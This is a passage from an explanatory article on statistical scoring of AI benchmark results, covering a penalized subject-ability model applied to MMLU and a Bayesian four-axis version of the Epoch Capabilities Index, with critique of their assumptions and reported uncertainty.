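Lₜ measures how badly the curves fit the results in subject t, and dividing by the number of items Jₜ keeps subjects with many items from dominating. The second term penalizes subject abilities that differ from the general ability θ_G. Each subject's ability is estimated separately if λ is 0, and all subjects share one ability if λ is infinite. Xie and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out results.

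The penalty works much like a prior. It shrinks the estimate of a system's ability in a subject towards its general ability instead of towards the average system. The result is a single number with no measure of uncertainty, unlike a posterior.

#### Theory and simulation

Xie and colleagues prove that the typical error in a subject's abilities is, up to a constant factor, no larger than the smaller of these two quantities:

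- **Using the subject alone:** √(1/min(N, Jₜ))
- **Pooling all subjects:** √(1/min(N, J)) + h

N is the number of systems, J is the total number of items, and h is the largest sine for any subject. Pooling therefore helps the method when the subjects are similar and does little harm otherwise.

For MMLU, the theorem doesn't guarantee that borrowing improves on separate estimates. With 91 items, the first quantity is 0.10, while the second is at least 0.75 because the most unusual subject has an estimated sine of 0.749. Most subjects, however, are far more similar than this worst case.

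The simulation gives better evidence of a practical gain. Xie and colleagues simulated 100 systems and 18 subjects with 50 to 100 items each, varied the largest sine from about 0.1 to 0.5, and repeated each setting 100 times. Their estimates of subject ability were much more accurate than separate estimates at every level. They were about as accurate as full pooling at 0.1 and 0.2, and clearly more accurate from 0.3 up. For general ability, the three methods differed little.

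Even the most varied simulated subjects were quite similar, since a sine of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.87 with the common ability. Four MMLU subjects had sines above 0.5. The simulation also left out guessing, which is possible on MMLU's four-option items.

#### Results on MMLU

The median sine was 0.106, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 between subject ability and general ability. For professional psychology, the sine was 0.000. This doesn't prove that the subject measures nothing beyond general ability, because the penalty can shrink a small difference between the two abilities to zero.

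College mathematics departed furthest from the general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.44. Other mathematics subjects, physics, global facts and moral scenarios also departed noticeably. Some of these departures could be noise, because many systems do little better than guessing in mathematics. Noise is a less likely explanation for moral scenarios, which has 895 items.

About a fifth of the items had an estimated slope of zero, so they had no influence on the scores. Systems passed these items 17% of the time on average, below the 25% expected from guessing, and stronger systems tended to do slightly worse on them. Tempting wrong options or errors in the answer key would explain both findings. Because the factor scores ignore such items, they have an advantage over plain accuracy, which gives systems credit for matching a wrong key.

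The new overall ranking had a rank correlation of 0.96 with average accuracy, and the two rankings shared 19 of their top 20 systems. Full pooling changed the ranks more, moving 271 systems down by over 1,000 places and their median rank from 234 to 1,399. Qwen2-72B, for example, was 17th in the new ranking and 734th under full pooling. A system's rank can depend heavily on whether the analyst lets subjects differ.

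Xie and colleagues conclude that their scores are more reliable than those of competing methods. The simulation supports this for accuracy in subjects with few items, but the main analysis of MMLU includes no reliability coefficient or standard errors, so readers can't tell whether the systems in 5th and 15th place really differ. Better scoring also can't correct for leaked test questions. Seventeen of the top 20 systems belong to a single series, and leaderboard users had already questioned its unusually high results.

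### A four-axis index with intervals

A 2026 Bayesian version of the Epoch Capabilities Index reports an interval with every score. It replaces the index's single capability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA", which covers older question-answering benchmarks. It also places groups of people on the same axes, from average adults to committees of experts.

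Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and a typical test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the algorithm found different sets of axes. Its developers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as less skilled people on every axis, and that each new release in a family of AI systems probably improves on the previous one. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, and the index predicted left-out scores better.

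When a new system has few results, its position comes largely from the assumption that it improves on its predecessor, so a rising trend within a family partly reflects this assumption. The legacy axis is an extreme case. Nobody has tested frontier systems on the benchmarks that define it most clearly, so the developers left it out of their forecasts.

The published intervals in the main charts come from only six of the ten runs, so they also leave out uncertainty about where to place the groups of people. Those six runs agreed on the placement, but the other four fit the data equally well and placed the groups 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis on average. For comparison, the forecasts mostly use systems whose posterior standard deviation is below 0.33. How often an algorithm reaches a solution depends partly on where it starts, so the six-to-four split doesn't mean that the first solution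 has a 60% chance of being right.
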